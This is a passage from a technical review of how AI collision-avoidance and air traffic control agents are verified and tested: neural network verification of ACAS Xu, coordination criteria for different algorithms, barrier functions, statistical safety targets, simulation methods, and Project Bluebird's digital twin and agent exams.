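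Testing each policy against a pool of others requires no such agreement, but it takes a lot of computing. For one card game, Wolski and colleagues trained 176 policies at up to nine hours each, or as much as 66 days on a single processor. Companies would also have to contribute policies they consider secret, and the number of version combinations grows quickly. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) warn in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* that a policy trained against the pool may learn to work tolerably with every partner without being ideal for any of them. They propose keeping several specialised policies and choosing between them by inferring what the partner intends, although a wrong inference would select the wrong policy.

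Where one organisation controls all the traffic, it can avoid the problem by planning for every aircraft jointly. Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, object that learned policies are hard to verify and are often trained in unrealistically simple conditions. Their alternative, Mallard, uses written strategies and tests each plan up to an hour ahead in a simulated copy of the sector, which can include changes in wind, slow pilots and 15 minutes without radio contact. If solving one conflict creates another, Mallard tries to solve that too before it issues any instruction. But it needs fixed lanes and authority over every aircraft in the sector, and it has had only preliminary tests in simplified scenarios. If neighbouring sectors used different planners, the planners would still react to each other at the boundary.

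Updates complicate any arrangement that depends on testing particular policies together. *Unilateral Adoption of LLM-Written Policy Weights* (2026) examines a procedure for drones serving as temporary phone masts over a disaster area. A language model writes new settings for one drone, which tries them while the others keep their old ones. If that drone's own score improves enough, the whole fleet receives the new settings. The trial doesn't test what happens when all the drones change together. The definition of equilibrium has the same limitation, since it considers only one side changing at a time. For example, a drone that speeds up to claim a crossing may do well while the others give way, but once the whole fleet has the update, none of them gives way. A company therefore needs to test an update with its entire fleet running it, alongside the versions its competitors are flying at the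 time.

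## What can be proved about components and their combination

Testing an update alongside competitors' current versions covers only the encounters that the testers run. A mathematical proof can cover every encounter within stated limits, including those nobody thought of, but it applies to a model of the aircraft and software, so its value depends on how accurate that model is. Researchers can now prove a good deal about a single neural network, less about an aircraft that follows a network's advice, and much less about several aircraft that use different products.

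### Checking every input to one network

The most studied networks in this field come from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for drones. Its developers replaced a lookup table of more than two gigabytes with 45 small neural networks that need less than three megabytes. Each network takes five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", and weak and strong turns to the left and right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

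A developer may want to be sure that a network never chooses "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Testing a million inputs still leaves the inputs between them untested. A verifier is a program that proves or disproves such a rule by searching for an input that breaks it. If it can show that no such input exists, the rule holds for every input in which the intruder is straight ahead and approaching.

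This is possible because the networks consist of simple parts. Each node computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies the function max(0, z), known as a ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Once we know which nodes have positive sums, the whole network reduces to a linear formula, and standard methods can find the formula's highest and lowest values exactly.

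A toy network takes one input x, the intruder's sideways offset, which lies between −2 and 2 nautical miles. Its two nodes compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and its output is their sum. A verifier can prove that the output never exceeds 2 by checking each combination of active and inactive nodes. If only the first node is active, x lies between 0 and 2 and the output is x. If only the second is active, x lies between −2 and 0 and the output is −x. In the other two cases, x and the output can only be 0. These four cases cover infinitely many inputs, but a network with 300 nodes has 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

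*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents an algorithm that skips most of the possible cases by splitting a node into two cases only when it has to. The algorithm keeps narrowing the range of values that each node can take. If a node's sum turns out to be positive throughout the region, the node needs no split. Splitting about 10% of the nodes was often enough.

Katz and colleagues proved the rule about an intruder straight ahead for all 42 networks they checked. Checking a rule about distant, slow intruders took about 110 hours of computing for 41 networks, and the program ran out of time on four more. Another rule, that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-rated advice when the intruder is far away and slow, failed in 35 networks. They report that this behaviour was later judged acceptable because the networks are biased towards repeating their previous advice. A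 counterexample can therefore result from a badly chosen requirement as well as from a bad network.

Verifiers have since become much faster. Their developers compete every year on standard problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that eight teams took part in 2025. The 2026 results list 13 tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that three of them settled all 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks within the limit of 116 seconds each. They proved 139 of the properties and found counterexamples to the other 47.

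Larger networks are harder to verify, but size is not the only difficulty. The winning tool proved all 18 properties of an image-recognition network with 138 million parameters, but each property concerned only limited changes to one picture. On a new set of 60 questions about much smaller image networks, chosen partly for their difficulty, the best tool answered 38. The ACAS Xu questions cover a large region of inputs, but the network is tiny, so success on them does not show that a verifier could handle a large traffic-planning model over its full range of traffic.

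The verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer on the main problems that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the overall winner gave one such answer. Many verifiers also reason about exact numbers, but computers round, so an input very close to the limit can pass on one machine and fail on another. Ladner and colleagues fixed the software version and the tolerance to make results repeatable, but the problem remains for a network that later runs on different avionics. One longer-term goal of the competition is for tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

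### From the network to the flight

An aircraft advised to turn may still collide with the intruder, because it may turn too slowly or the network may advise the opposite turn a second later. Closed-loop verification follows the whole cycle, in which the network gives advice, the aircraft moves, and its new position becomes the network's next input. The verifier looks for any sequence of these steps that ends in a near mid-air collision (NMAC).

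Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried this for the 45 networks over their full design range. They generously assumed that the intruder flew straight at constant speed, that the drone's sensors were perfect, and that the drone followed each piece of advice immediately and exactly. They defined an NMAC as passing within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation. Each encounter began with the aircraft more than ten nautical miles apart.

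Bak and Tran worked backwards from the NMACs. They divided all possible NMACs into about 1.27 million groups and calculated where the aircraft in each group must have been one second earlier. They then ran the networks on those positions to see whether the advice would have led to the NMAC. If so, they went back another second, continuing until no earlier position was possible or the aircraft were outside the ten-mile range. To keep the number of network runs finite, they rounded the inputs, at first to steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. They then replayed any failures on the original networks without rounding.

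The search usually found an NMAC in less than a minute, and the original networks failed in the same encounters. In one, a fast intruder came into range and the network advised a turn at once, but the drone was too slow to get clear. In a more worrying case, the intruder approached from behind and the drone was already moving out of its path when the network turned it back into that path, causing an NMAC that would not have happened without the system.

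A third encounter lasted 159 seconds. A few seconds before the NMAC, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. At that moment the intruder's bearing passed directly behind the drone, where the recorded angle jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the failure. They would have been unlikely to find such cases by random simulation. In 150 million simulated encounters in which vertical separation was shrinking, Bak and Tran found only about seven NMACs.

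A proof of safety succeeded when the drone was restricted to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. It covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. But those speeds are about 590 to 710 knots, faster than airliners normally cruise, and the original networks failed in an encounter at 964 feet per second, just below that range. The proof also applies only to the version with rounded inputs, although a manufacturer could build the rounding into its product.

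Another gap in the proof is that it checks for NMACs only once a second. Two aircraft closing at more than 1,000 feet per second could cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone between checks. Bak and Tran note that existing methods could extend the analysis to continuous time. This gap does not affect their counterexamples, each of which shows an actual failure in the model. But the counterexamples concern an early neural-network prototype and do not show that the table-based ACAS Xu has the same faults.

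Julian (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, used closed-loop checks to prove that other networks, inspired by ACAS X, were safe as long as the aircraft's motion stayed within certain bounds. Relaxing those bounds could lead to unsafe encounters. Adding penalties during flight to change the networks' advice, or lowering the penalty for alerts in the design, could restore safety.

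Another approach is to prove which actions are safe in each situation, then check that the network always chooses one of them. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) applies this to a network that gives vertical advice. The check found a situation in which the network had advised a climb of at least 1,500 feet a minute and then unsafely reversed it to a descent. The proof about safe actions does not depend on the network, so after retraining a developer would only have to repeat the check.

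Closed-loop verification has its own, smaller annual comparison of tools. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four tools applied to 12 problems. In the problem on collision avoidance, only one of the two aircraft carries the collision-avoidance system, and the other flies straight and level. Verifying two equipped aircraft would require following both networks at once. The standard file format for neural-network verification could not express a property involving several networks until a new version came out in 2026.

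### Compatible manoeuvres from different algorithms

Following two networks at once may be unnecessary if each can be shown to meet a common condition. At NASA, Muñoz, Butler and colleagues proposed such a condition in *A Criteria Standard for Conflict Resolution* (2010). It lets airlines and avionics companies use different algorithms and keep them secret. Each aircraft needs only the positions and velocities that others broadcast, and aircraft do not exchange messages about their intentions. Researchers call this implicit coordination.

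Let s be the position of one aircraft relative to the other, D the required separation, and v′ the relative velocity after a proposed manoeuvre. The manoeuvre is acceptable if

s·v′ ≥ R·ε·det(s, v′), where R = √(|s|² − D²) ÷ D

The dot product s·v′ is negative when the aircraft are getting closer. The determinant, det(s, v′) = sₓv′ᵧ − sᵧv′ₓ, shows on which side they will pass. Both aircraft must use the same value of ε, either +1 or −1, which means they agree on a side.

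For example, two aircraft fly head-on at 480 knots each, 13 nautical miles apart, with a required separation of 5 nautical miles. R is then 12 ÷ 5, or 2.4. If only one aircraft manoeuvres, it must turn by just over 45 degrees to meet the condition. The next table shows what happens when the first aircraft makes this turn to the left and the other either flies straight or turns left or right by the same angle.

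| First aircraft | Second aircraft | Closest distance (nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|
| Turns left | Flies straight | 5.0 |
| Turns left | Turns left | 9.2 |
| Turns left | Turns right | 0 |

In the last row, each manoeuvre would have solved the conflict if the other aircraft had flown straight. Together they lead to a collision, because both aircraft move to the same side. The two aircraft used different values of ε.

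The general proof is short. Define

f(w) = s·w − R·ε·det(s, w)

so that a relative velocity w is acceptable when f(w) is at least zero. Let v be the current relative velocity, a the relative velocity if only the first aircraft manoeuvres, and b the one if only the second does. If both manoeuvre, the result is a + b − v. Since f is linear,

f(a + b − v) = f(a) + f(b) − f(v)

The first two terms are at least zero because both algorithms meet the condition. The aircraft are in conflict, so f(v) is negative, and subtracting it makes the total positive. The combined manoeuvre is therefore acceptable too. The argument does not depend on how either algorithm found its manoeuvre, so one could be a handwritten rule and the other a trained network. An algorithm that proposes several manoeuvres could also discard those that fail the condition.

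Narkawicz and Muñoz (2011), in *State-Based Implicit Coordination and Applications*, checked the underlying theory with a program that verifies every step of a proof. They also compared particular algorithms, including modified voltage potential, which makes aircraft behave as if they repelled each other. This method is guaranteed to resolve a conflict if the other aircraft uses either of two other algorithms, but not if both aircraft use modified voltage potential. Compatibility therefore has to be proved even when every aircraft runs the same software.

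These proofs assume exact data. If the aircraft choose ε according to the side on which they would pass anyway, a small measurement error in a nearly head-on encounter could make them choose different values. In *Coordination Logic for Repulsive Resolution Maneuvers*, Narkawicz, Muñoz and Dutle give a method for choosing the direction, but it guarantees agreement only with "perfectly reliable computations and information". Muñoz and colleagues suggest adding safety buffers to allow for measurement errors.

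The proofs also assume that aircraft change direction instantly. In the head-on example, a 45-degree turn at 1.5 degrees per second takes 30 seconds. In that time, two aircraft that kept flying straight would go from 13 nautical miles apart to 5. An algorithm can discard manoeuvres that would take too long, but it must then act earlier, when its forecast of the other aircraft's path is less reliable.

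Finally, the condition covers two aircraft at a time. A manoeuvre that is acceptable for one neighbour may create a conflict with another, and there may be no manoeuvre that suits them all. A European concept described in *Priority Rules in a Distributed ATM* uses priority rules to determine which aircraft has to move, and uses implicit coordination instead only when little time remains.

### Reserving room for any number of aircraft

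In *Formal verification of distributed aircraft controllers* (2013), Sarah Loos, David Renshaw and André Platzer proved separation for any number of aircraft, including new ones that approach while others are already manoeuvring. Each aircraft keeps a disc of airspace free in which it could circle. It flies normally while its disc stays clear of the others, and circles inside its disc if that disc is about to overlap another. Adding an aircraft adds another disc but does not change the argument for the existing aircraft.

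This needs a lot of space. An airliner flying at 480 knots and turning at 1.5 degrees per second follows a circle about ten nautical miles across. Drones that can hover need much less. The proof also assumes that every aircraft follows the procedure and has accurate information about its neighbours. It covers only safety, so it doesn't rule out aircraft circling indefinitely.

Platzer had earlier worked with Edmund Clarke on a roundabout-like manoeuvre, with curved entry paths that aircraft can fly instead of instant turns. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) drops a different assumption, that the intruder behaves predictably. It treats the encounter as a game between two aircraft deciding independently. The aim is to find conditions under which one aircraft can avoid a collision whatever the other does within its physical limits. Such a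 guarantee is more useful when the other aircraft is unfamiliar, but it requires earlier action or more room.

### Contracts and circular reasoning

A more general way to divide a proof among companies is to write an assume-guarantee contract for each system, which states an assumption about the system's surroundings and a guarantee that holds if the assumption is true. Brat's *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance* describes a NASA tool called Prophecy that applies this idea to a single network. It infers likely contracts from the network, each linking a region of inputs to an output, and then tries to prove them. Contracts between systems are harder because one system's guarantee is another's assumption.

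Suppose system A is a ground tool that keeps flights apart, and system B is an airline's route planner. A needs 40 seconds to work out and send safe routes. If B changes its plan at most once a minute, A can finish before the next change and will issue new routes at most once a minute. B replans whenever A's routes change, so if A issues new routes at most once a minute, B will change its plan at most once a minute.

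It is tempting to conclude that both will keep to this limit. But if P(A) and P(B) stand for the two promises, the contracts state only that

P(B) ⇒ P(A) and P(A) ⇒ P(B)

Both statements are true if both promises are kept or if both are broken. A and B could send each other new plans every few seconds without either violating its contract, because each contract applies only while the other side keeps its promise.

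The reasoning becomes valid if the contracts take account of time. A's contract could require that if B has kept its promise through minute n, A keeps its own through minute n + 1. B's contract would be the same with the roles reversed, and both systems would have to keep their promises in the first minute unconditionally. If either system ever broke its promise, there would be a first minute in which this happened. Both systems would have kept their promises until then, so their contracts would require them to do so in that minute too, which is a contradiction. Jayadev Misra and Mani Chandy introduced this kind of argument for networks of computer processes in 1981.

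Only one system needs the delay, so B may respond to A's actions within the same minute, provided that A responds only to B's actions from earlier minutes. If both respond within the same minute, they can violate their guarantees simultaneously, and the argument fails because neither did so first. A's designers could also avoid the circular dependence by having A read B's plan only once a minute. A would then stay within its limit whatever B did, but its routes might be based on a plan almost a minute old.

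When two components' promises depend on each other and have no deadline, adding a delay does not guarantee that either component will act. Suppose A promises to approve a route eventually if B commits to it, and B promises to commit eventually if A approves. They can wait for each other forever without breaking either contract, because there is never a moment at which a promise has definitely been broken. One of them has to act without waiting for the other. For example, B might commit within one minute regardless of what A does, and A might then have another minute to approve.

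The quantities in the contracts also have to be compatible. If A can handle up to 10 changed flights a minute but B guarantees only that there will be no more than 12, the two contracts cannot be combined, even if the timing is right. The small-gain theorem has a similar condition, which is that responses must shrink as they travel round a loop. If the national flow tool can also make B replan, B's guarantee has to include an assumption about that tool, whose operator may not have agreed to any contract.

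### Barrier functions for many aircraft

Contracts limit what systems may do to each other over time. A barrier function instead limits how quickly aircraft may approach danger. It is a function h(x) of the traffic situation x that is positive in safe situations and zero at the edge of the safe region. The aircraft may take an action only if

dh/dt ≥ −α·h(x), with α > 0

The margin h can therefore shrink at a rate of at most α times its current value. If this inequality always holds, h(t) is at least h(0)·e^(−αt), which never becomes negative.

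For many drones, a simple choice is one function for each pair:

hᵢⱼ = dᵢⱼ − D

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between drones i and j, and D is the required separation. Let D be 100 metres and α be 0.1 per second. Two drones that are 400 metres apart may approach each other at up to 30 metres per second. At 200 metres the limit falls to 10 metres per second, and at 100 metres they may not get any closer.

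Each drone controls only its own speed, so the drones have to divide the limit between them. At 400 metres, each might be allowed to contribute 15 metres per second. If one company's drones use 15 and another's use 20, the total is 35 and the guarantee is lost. A common standard would therefore have to specify D, α and each drone's share. As with NASA's condition, companies could keep their policies secret, because a filter would only have to change actions that broke the inequality.

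This simple barrier function may still require more braking than the drones can achieve. If they are closing at 30 metres per second, staying within the limit initially requires the closing speed to fall by about 3 metres per second every second. If the drones can together reduce it by only 2 metres per second every second, they can satisfy the inequality at one moment and have no permitted action the next. Designers avoid this by including stopping distance in h. For aircraft that cannot hover, h has to include room to turn instead.

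In larger groups, the inequalities can also conflict. Fifty drones form 1,225 pairs, and each drone has to satisfy up to 49 inequalities at once. If a drone is between two others, every move away from one may bring it too close to the other. Proving that each pair has a safe action therefore does not prove that some action is safe for every pair at once. The inequality also does not ensure progress, since two drones meeting head-on could both slow almost to a standstill, with neither going around the other.

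Finding a good barrier function by hand is difficult when the motion is complicated, so researchers train neural networks to represent one. Training reduces violations in the sampled situations but leaves the situations between them unchecked. A learned barrier function guarantees safety only after a verifier has confirmed, throughout the region, that every situation the network marks as safe is safe and that an aircraft starting in one never leaves the safe set.

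The 2026 verification competition described by Ladner and colleagues included 12 questions about learned safety functions of this kind. Three tools settled all 12, with proofs for six and counterexamples for the other six. The set deliberately includes functions from before and after fine-tuning, so these results don't mean that half of learned safety functions fail in practice. They show why a function that works in training still needs to be verified. The tasks were small, with situations described by two to six numbers.

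A function is verified only for the model used in the proof. In this benchmark, the network that the verifier checks includes both the vehicle's motion and its control policy, so retraining the policy requires a new proof. The proof also doesn't cover gusts stronger than the model allows, or a neighbouring vehicle that takes less than its share of the avoiding action.

### Obstacles to proofs about real traffic

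The number of possible situations grows very quickly with the number of aircraft. Describing two aircraft at the same altitude takes five numbers, the same five that the ACAS Xu networks use. Each additional aircraft adds four: two for position, one for heading and one for speed. If each number can take only ten values, two aircraft have 100,000 combinations, three have a billion, and ten have 10³⁷. These counts leave out altitude, weather and the internal state of each company's software.

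Researchers can sometimes reduce the number of states they must analyse by merging those whose differences do not affect later behaviour. De Santis and colleagues developed algorithms to do this for their analysis of the airport procedure. Such methods work best when many participants follow the same rules. If each fleet used a different trained policy, far fewer states could be merged.

A joint proof would also require every company's model, and a regulator would have to repeat it after each update. Common conditions and contracts reduce this burden because each company proves a property of its own product. The regulator still has to trust or check that proof, which is one reason proofs that an independent program can check would be valuable.

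People are harder to model than aircraft. A verifier can allow pilots some freedom. In the problem Sasaki and colleagues describe, for example, a pilot told "clear of conflict" may speed up or slow down the climb, or leave it unchanged. But if the model lets pilots ignore all advice, some encounters will end in a collision, so safety cannot be proved. Excluding that behaviour makes the proof easier but less realistic, since pilots do not always follow TCAS instructions. A realistic claim about pilots would have to be a probability based on data about how they behave.

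Run-time monitors can check some assumptions, but interaction can make an assumption fail in the very encounter the proof is meant to cover. Suppose two drones carry the same collision-avoidance system, and its manufacturer has proved that it avoids any intruder flying straight. When the drones meet, the first turns to avoid the second. The proof then no longer applies to the second drone, because the first is not flying straight. When the second drone turns as well, the proof no longer applies to the first drone either.

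## What simulation and testing can show

Engineers can still test two drones' systems together in a simulator when each drone's manoeuvre breaks the assumption behind the other's proof. They need a working copy of each product, but not its source code. However, air traffic accidents are so rare that simulation requires an enormous number of runs.

### How many hours a safety target takes

Suppose accidents happen at random at a steady rate of λ per flight hour. The chance of having none in n independent hours is e^(−λn). After n hours without an accident, the 95% upper bound on λ is the rate at which such a lucky run would have had only a 5% chance:

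e^(−λn) = 0.05, which gives λ ≈ 3 ÷ n

After a million hours without an accident, the true rate could therefore still be three per million.

Europe's target for air traffic management is far stricter, at 1.55 accidents per 100 million flight hours. Supporting a claim that the target is met takes about 193 million accident-free flight hours, equivalent to 100 aircraft flying nonstop for 220 years. The target comes from *ESARR 4*, a requirement that EUROCONTROL's Safety Regulation Commission drafted in 2000. According to *Quantitative Safety Levels*, it covers commercial air transport accidents that air traffic management directly contributes to in the European Civil Aviation Conference region.

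The target covers controllers, radar, procedures and software together, so a single tool may account for only part of the risk it allows. The *TLS Apportionment Method* (TLS is the target level of safety) describes how to divide a national target among phases of flight, functions or subsystems. It also lists looser targets for less severe events. The 1% share in the last row below is illustrative.

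| Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Applies to | Hours needed with no event | Hours needed if one event occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Third most severe class of event | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | Second most severe class | 300,000 | 474,000 |
| 1.55 in 100 million | Accidents, all of air traffic management | 193 million | 306 million |
| 1.55 in 10 billion | Accidents, one tool with 1% of the allowance | 19 billion | 31 billion |

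Accidents are so rare that they barely provide enough data even to set safety targets. The Safety Regulation Commission's *A Method for States to Determine National ATM Safety Minima* includes a fallback for countries that recorded no accidents between 1988 and 1999.

The hours also have to be independent and representative. A thousand flights through the same storm, handled with the same version of the same tools, face most of the same risks, so they provide much less evidence than a thousand independent trials. Hours from quiet summer mornings are weak evidence of how the systems would behave on winter evenings.

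A simulator can supply the necessary flight hours. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes one that runs a single sector about 50 times faster than real time. With 15 aircraft in the sector, a thousand computers would simulate 193 million flight hours in 11 days. But this would only put an upper bound on the accident rate in the simulator. If the simulator leaves out a fault that occurs once in ten million real flight hours, running it for longer will never reveal that fault.

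### Ways to need fewer runs

Most flight hours contain nothing that would test a collision-avoidance system. An encounter model lets researchers skip them. It is a statistical description, usually fitted to radar recordings, of how aircraft come close to each other: their altitudes, speeds, turns and climbs. A computer draws as many encounters from it as the testers want, and they calculate the risk as

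collisions per hour = encounters per hour × P(NMAC given an encounter) × P(collision given an NMAC)

A near mid-air collision (NMAC) here means two aircraft passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Suppose an encounter happens once in 10,000 flight hours, one encounter in 1,000 ends in an NMAC, and one NMAC in ten is a collision. The collision rate is then one in 100 million hours. Testers could therefore expect to see about 100 NMACs by simulating 100,000 encounters instead of a billion flight hours.

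The saving depends on the encounter rate staying the same. Radar recordings show traffic shaped by today's controllers and tools. If two new planning tools send aircraft through the same gap between storms, encounters may become twice as common, which would double the collision rate even though the simulated avoidance system performs as before. Many encounter models also describe only two aircraft, so they omit cases where an aircraft avoiding another turns towards a third.

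Within each encounter, testers usually rely on Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a run many times with random draws for wind, sensor errors and pilots' delays. It estimates a probability p, and with N independent runs the typical relative error is

1 ÷ √(N·p)

Plain Monte Carlo simulation takes 100 million runs to estimate a one-in-a-million probability with a relative error of 10%. It requires no theory of how failures arise, but its results depend on the distributions the testers choose and how they build them into the simulated loop. This is why Stroeve's estimates for ACAS Xa changed when altitude errors could affect the system's advice. A common mistake is to draw two pilots' delays independently when one congested radio frequency would delay both.

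Splitting methods reach rare events in stages. Testers might first simulate until some aircraft pass within five nautical miles, save those runs, and start many new copies from each saved moment. They do the same at three miles, then two, and so on down to an NMAC. The final probability is the product of the stages:

P(NMAC) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2 given stage 1) × … × P(stage 6 given stage 5)

If each of six stages has a probability of 10%, the probability of all six occurring is one in a million. In the ideal case, estimating that probability with 10% error takes about 32,000 partial runs instead of 100 million full runs.

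This method has two practical difficulties when products interact. The simulator must be able to save and restore the complete state of every system, which a competitor's sealed software may not allow. The stages must also mark progress toward the failure. When two planning tools push flights back and forth between sectors, the overload can build for hours while no two aircraft are close, so testers would need to define the stages by sector load rather than by the distance between aircraft.

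Adaptive stress testing gives up on estimating the probability and looks for failures directly. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues developed it on prototypes of ACAS X. A search program, often using reinforcement learning, controls the disturbances in the simulation. It earns a reward for causing an NMAC and loses points for each unlikely disturbance it uses, so it looks for the most probable sequence d₁, d₂, …, d_T that ends in failure:

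maximise log p(d₁) + log p(d₂) + … + log p(d_T), subject to an NMAC

Three slow pilot responses in a row, each with a 10% chance, have a probability of one in 1,000, so the search would rank them above an altimeter failure with a chance of one in a million. Testers can also run the search on two set-ups at once, looking for disturbances that cause an NMAC when the aircraft carry different products but not when they carry the same one. This would suit encounters between TCAS II and ACAS Xa, which Stroeve's comparison left out.

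Engineers can replay any failure that the search finds in the simulator and fix its cause. If it finds none, a different or longer search might still find one. How likely a failure appears also depends on the probabilities that people assigned to the disturbances, and the search can't try a disturbance that nobody included.

### Combinations of versions

These methods estimate the risk of one combination of systems, but real airspace will contain many. Ten systems form 45 pairs. If each system can be running its old or new version, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 configurations, and with three versions each there are 59,049. Airlines update aircraft a few at a time, so the proportion of a fleet on each version also matters.

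Software testers deal with this by testing every combination of versions for each pair of systems, instead of every configuration of all the systems. For ten systems with two versions each, six configurations are enough. In the first, every system runs its old version, so every pair is tested with both old. In the other five, each system runs its new version three times, and no two systems run it in the same three configurations. This is possible because there are exactly ten ways to choose three configurations out of five. Any two of these sets of three overlap, so any two systems are both new at least once. Because the sets differ, each system is also new at least once while the other is old.

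Pairwise coverage finds failures that two particular versions cause regardless of the other eight systems. It can miss a failure that requires three systems, such as the instability among the three planning tools whose responses were stable in pairs. Covering every combination of versions for any three systems takes 12 configurations, which is still manageable, though each needs its own set of simulated traffic. No such scheme can test an eleventh system whose maker did not take part.

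### When an update invalidates earlier evidence

After one system is updated, an earlier joint test remains valid only if the update does not change what the other systems receive. Testers can check this by feeding recorded inputs to the old and new versions, with the same random numbers, and comparing the outputs and their timing. As long as these match, every other system would have received the same information and done the same things, so the joint test remains valid for that recording. It stops being valid at the first difference, because the other systems would have responded to it, and the testers then have to continue from that moment with all the systems running.

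The airline tool that changed its response from 0.8 to 1.2 extra flights would fail this comparison on any recording in which the flow tool departed from its plan. It would pass on a recording of a quiet day, so the recordings also have to include disturbances.

Evidence can remain valid after a tool's behaviour visibly changes if it didn't depend on the details of the old behaviour. For example, if the argument for the whole system required only that the tool's gain stay below 0.9 and its response arrive within a minute, the argument still holds after an update that stays within both limits. Policies that learned together may have no such limits, and the earlier simulations with unfamiliar partners are a reason to test every new pairing.

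Suppose a regression suite, the set of tests that engineers repeat after each change, holds 10,000 recorded scenarios, and the new version behaves differently in 300. Testers would first run those 300 with every system in the loop. They would then add scenarios involving any system that reads the changed output, scenarios that have exposed faults before, and scenarios near the edge of the operating conditions. They would also run a random sample of the rest to check whether this selection missed any failures. If 300 randomly chosen scenarios all pass, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate among the remainder, so nearly 100 of them could still fail.

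### Project Bluebird's copy of London's airspace

The most detailed public work on testing AI for air traffic control comes from Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS (Britain's main air traffic control provider), the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. Pepper and colleagues describe the project's simulator, a digital twin, which is a virtual copy updated with data from the real system. It represents the 32 basic sectors of airspace above 19,500 feet that the London Area Control Centre manages, and draws on records of more than 20 million flights since 2016.

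In Bluebird's digital twin, a tester chooses which sectors to simulate, and aircraft elsewhere follow their recorded paths. When an aircraft enters a simulated sector, the twin calculates its movement using BADA, EUROCONTROL's standard model of aircraft performance, but replaces BADA's fixed values for speed, thrust and drag with random draws from distributions learned from past flights. BADA's energy equations rule out climbs that no aircraft could make. An AI agent (Bluebird's term for any AI-based tool for controllers, whatever its authority) can read the wind forecast but not the wind that moves the aircraft. Simulated pilots respond after a delay, and testers can make them misunderstand an instruction.

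Pepper and colleagues compared predictions with a week of real traffic from July 2019. For descending Boeing 737-800s, the twin's most likely prediction was off by an average of 17 knots in airspeed and 566 feet a minute in descent rate, compared with 23 knots and 1,009 feet a minute for BADA. An error of 566 feet a minute exceeds the 1,000-foot vertical separation if it lasts two minutes, so a range of possible paths is more useful than a single prediction. The durations of the generated descents matched those of real ones fairly well, with an average gap of about 32 seconds between the two distributions. These comparisons assess one aircraft at a time, but separation depends on the errors of two aircraft, which may be flying in the same wind.

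The replayed traffic is a more serious limitation for tests of interaction. If an agent hands over an aircraft late or at an awkward height, the aircraft in neighbouring sectors still fly as recorded, and no controller there changes a plan in response. The twin can simulate several sectors at once, under human or AI control, so testers can avoid this problem by extending the simulated area.

In Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, the researchers set out how they would argue that the twin is accurate enough. They use an assurance case, which breaks one main claim into smaller claims and lists the evidence each needs. The argument runs in steps:

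1. The stored data match what happened in the real airspace.
2. The twin's replay matches the stored data.
3. Its predictions match the replay.
4. Agents that rely on the twin get sufficiently accurate information.

Each step depends on the previous one being correct, which helps the researchers trace an error to its source. For example, the operational records sometimes contain "descend now" when the controller said "descend when ready". A simulated aircraft would then descend too early, and the error would look like a bad prediction. The researchers use radar data to find when the aircraft actually began to descend, then correct the record.

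Keane and colleagues do not yet claim that the twin has met the goal. The twin can't represent holding patterns or conditional instructions, and it treats "speed 250 knots or greater" as exactly 250. The data also exclude emergencies and military aircraft, some of the cases where an agent's behaviour would matter most. Pepper and colleagues say it is unclear whether regulators should assess the twin and the agents separately or together, because combining them could produce new behaviour.

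### Two agents take the trainees' exam

In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) gave two agents part of the practical assessment that NATS trainees face after a five-month basic course. One agent, Hawk, follows rules that engineers wrote after interviewing controllers. The other, Falcon, uses optimisation to adjust planned routes and altitudes until they satisfy its constraints. Neither is a trained model, although Bluebird has also developed agents using reinforcement learning.

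Each agent controlled three 30-minute exercises in a fictional sector called Medway, which the agent's developers had not seen. Instructors graded safety, controlling, planning and coordination, and a separate assessor then judged each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A candidate must be judged satisfactory in all of them. The researchers left out radio communication and human factors such as resilience after a mistake.

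In January 2025, Falcon passed only coordination, which meant delivering aircraft to the next sector at the agreed level, and Hawk passed nothing. In August, after changes to its rules, Hawk passed everything except safety. It failed safety because it gave one unsafe instruction and six times did not ensure separation, which means making sure aircraft would stay apart even if the controller issued no further instructions. Neither agent lost separation in the exercises for which the researchers quote safety comments, so both would have received full marks on a test that only counted such losses.

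To check the grading, the researchers had at least seven instructors independently score each of 19 runs, some by trainees and some by agents. Agreement was moderate, at 0.64 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings, and the instructors were about as consistent when scoring agents as when scoring trainees. Three exercises are a small sample that can expose poor technique but not a fault that appears once in a thousand hours.

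Computing power also affected the results. In *Exploring the potential of AI*, published by the air navigation industry association CANSO, NATS researcher Richard Cannon explains that one agent had to plan less far ahead to keep up with the exam in real time, which hurt its long-term planning. He considers the agent's basic method sound. A simulation that waited for the agent to finish would have hidden the problem.

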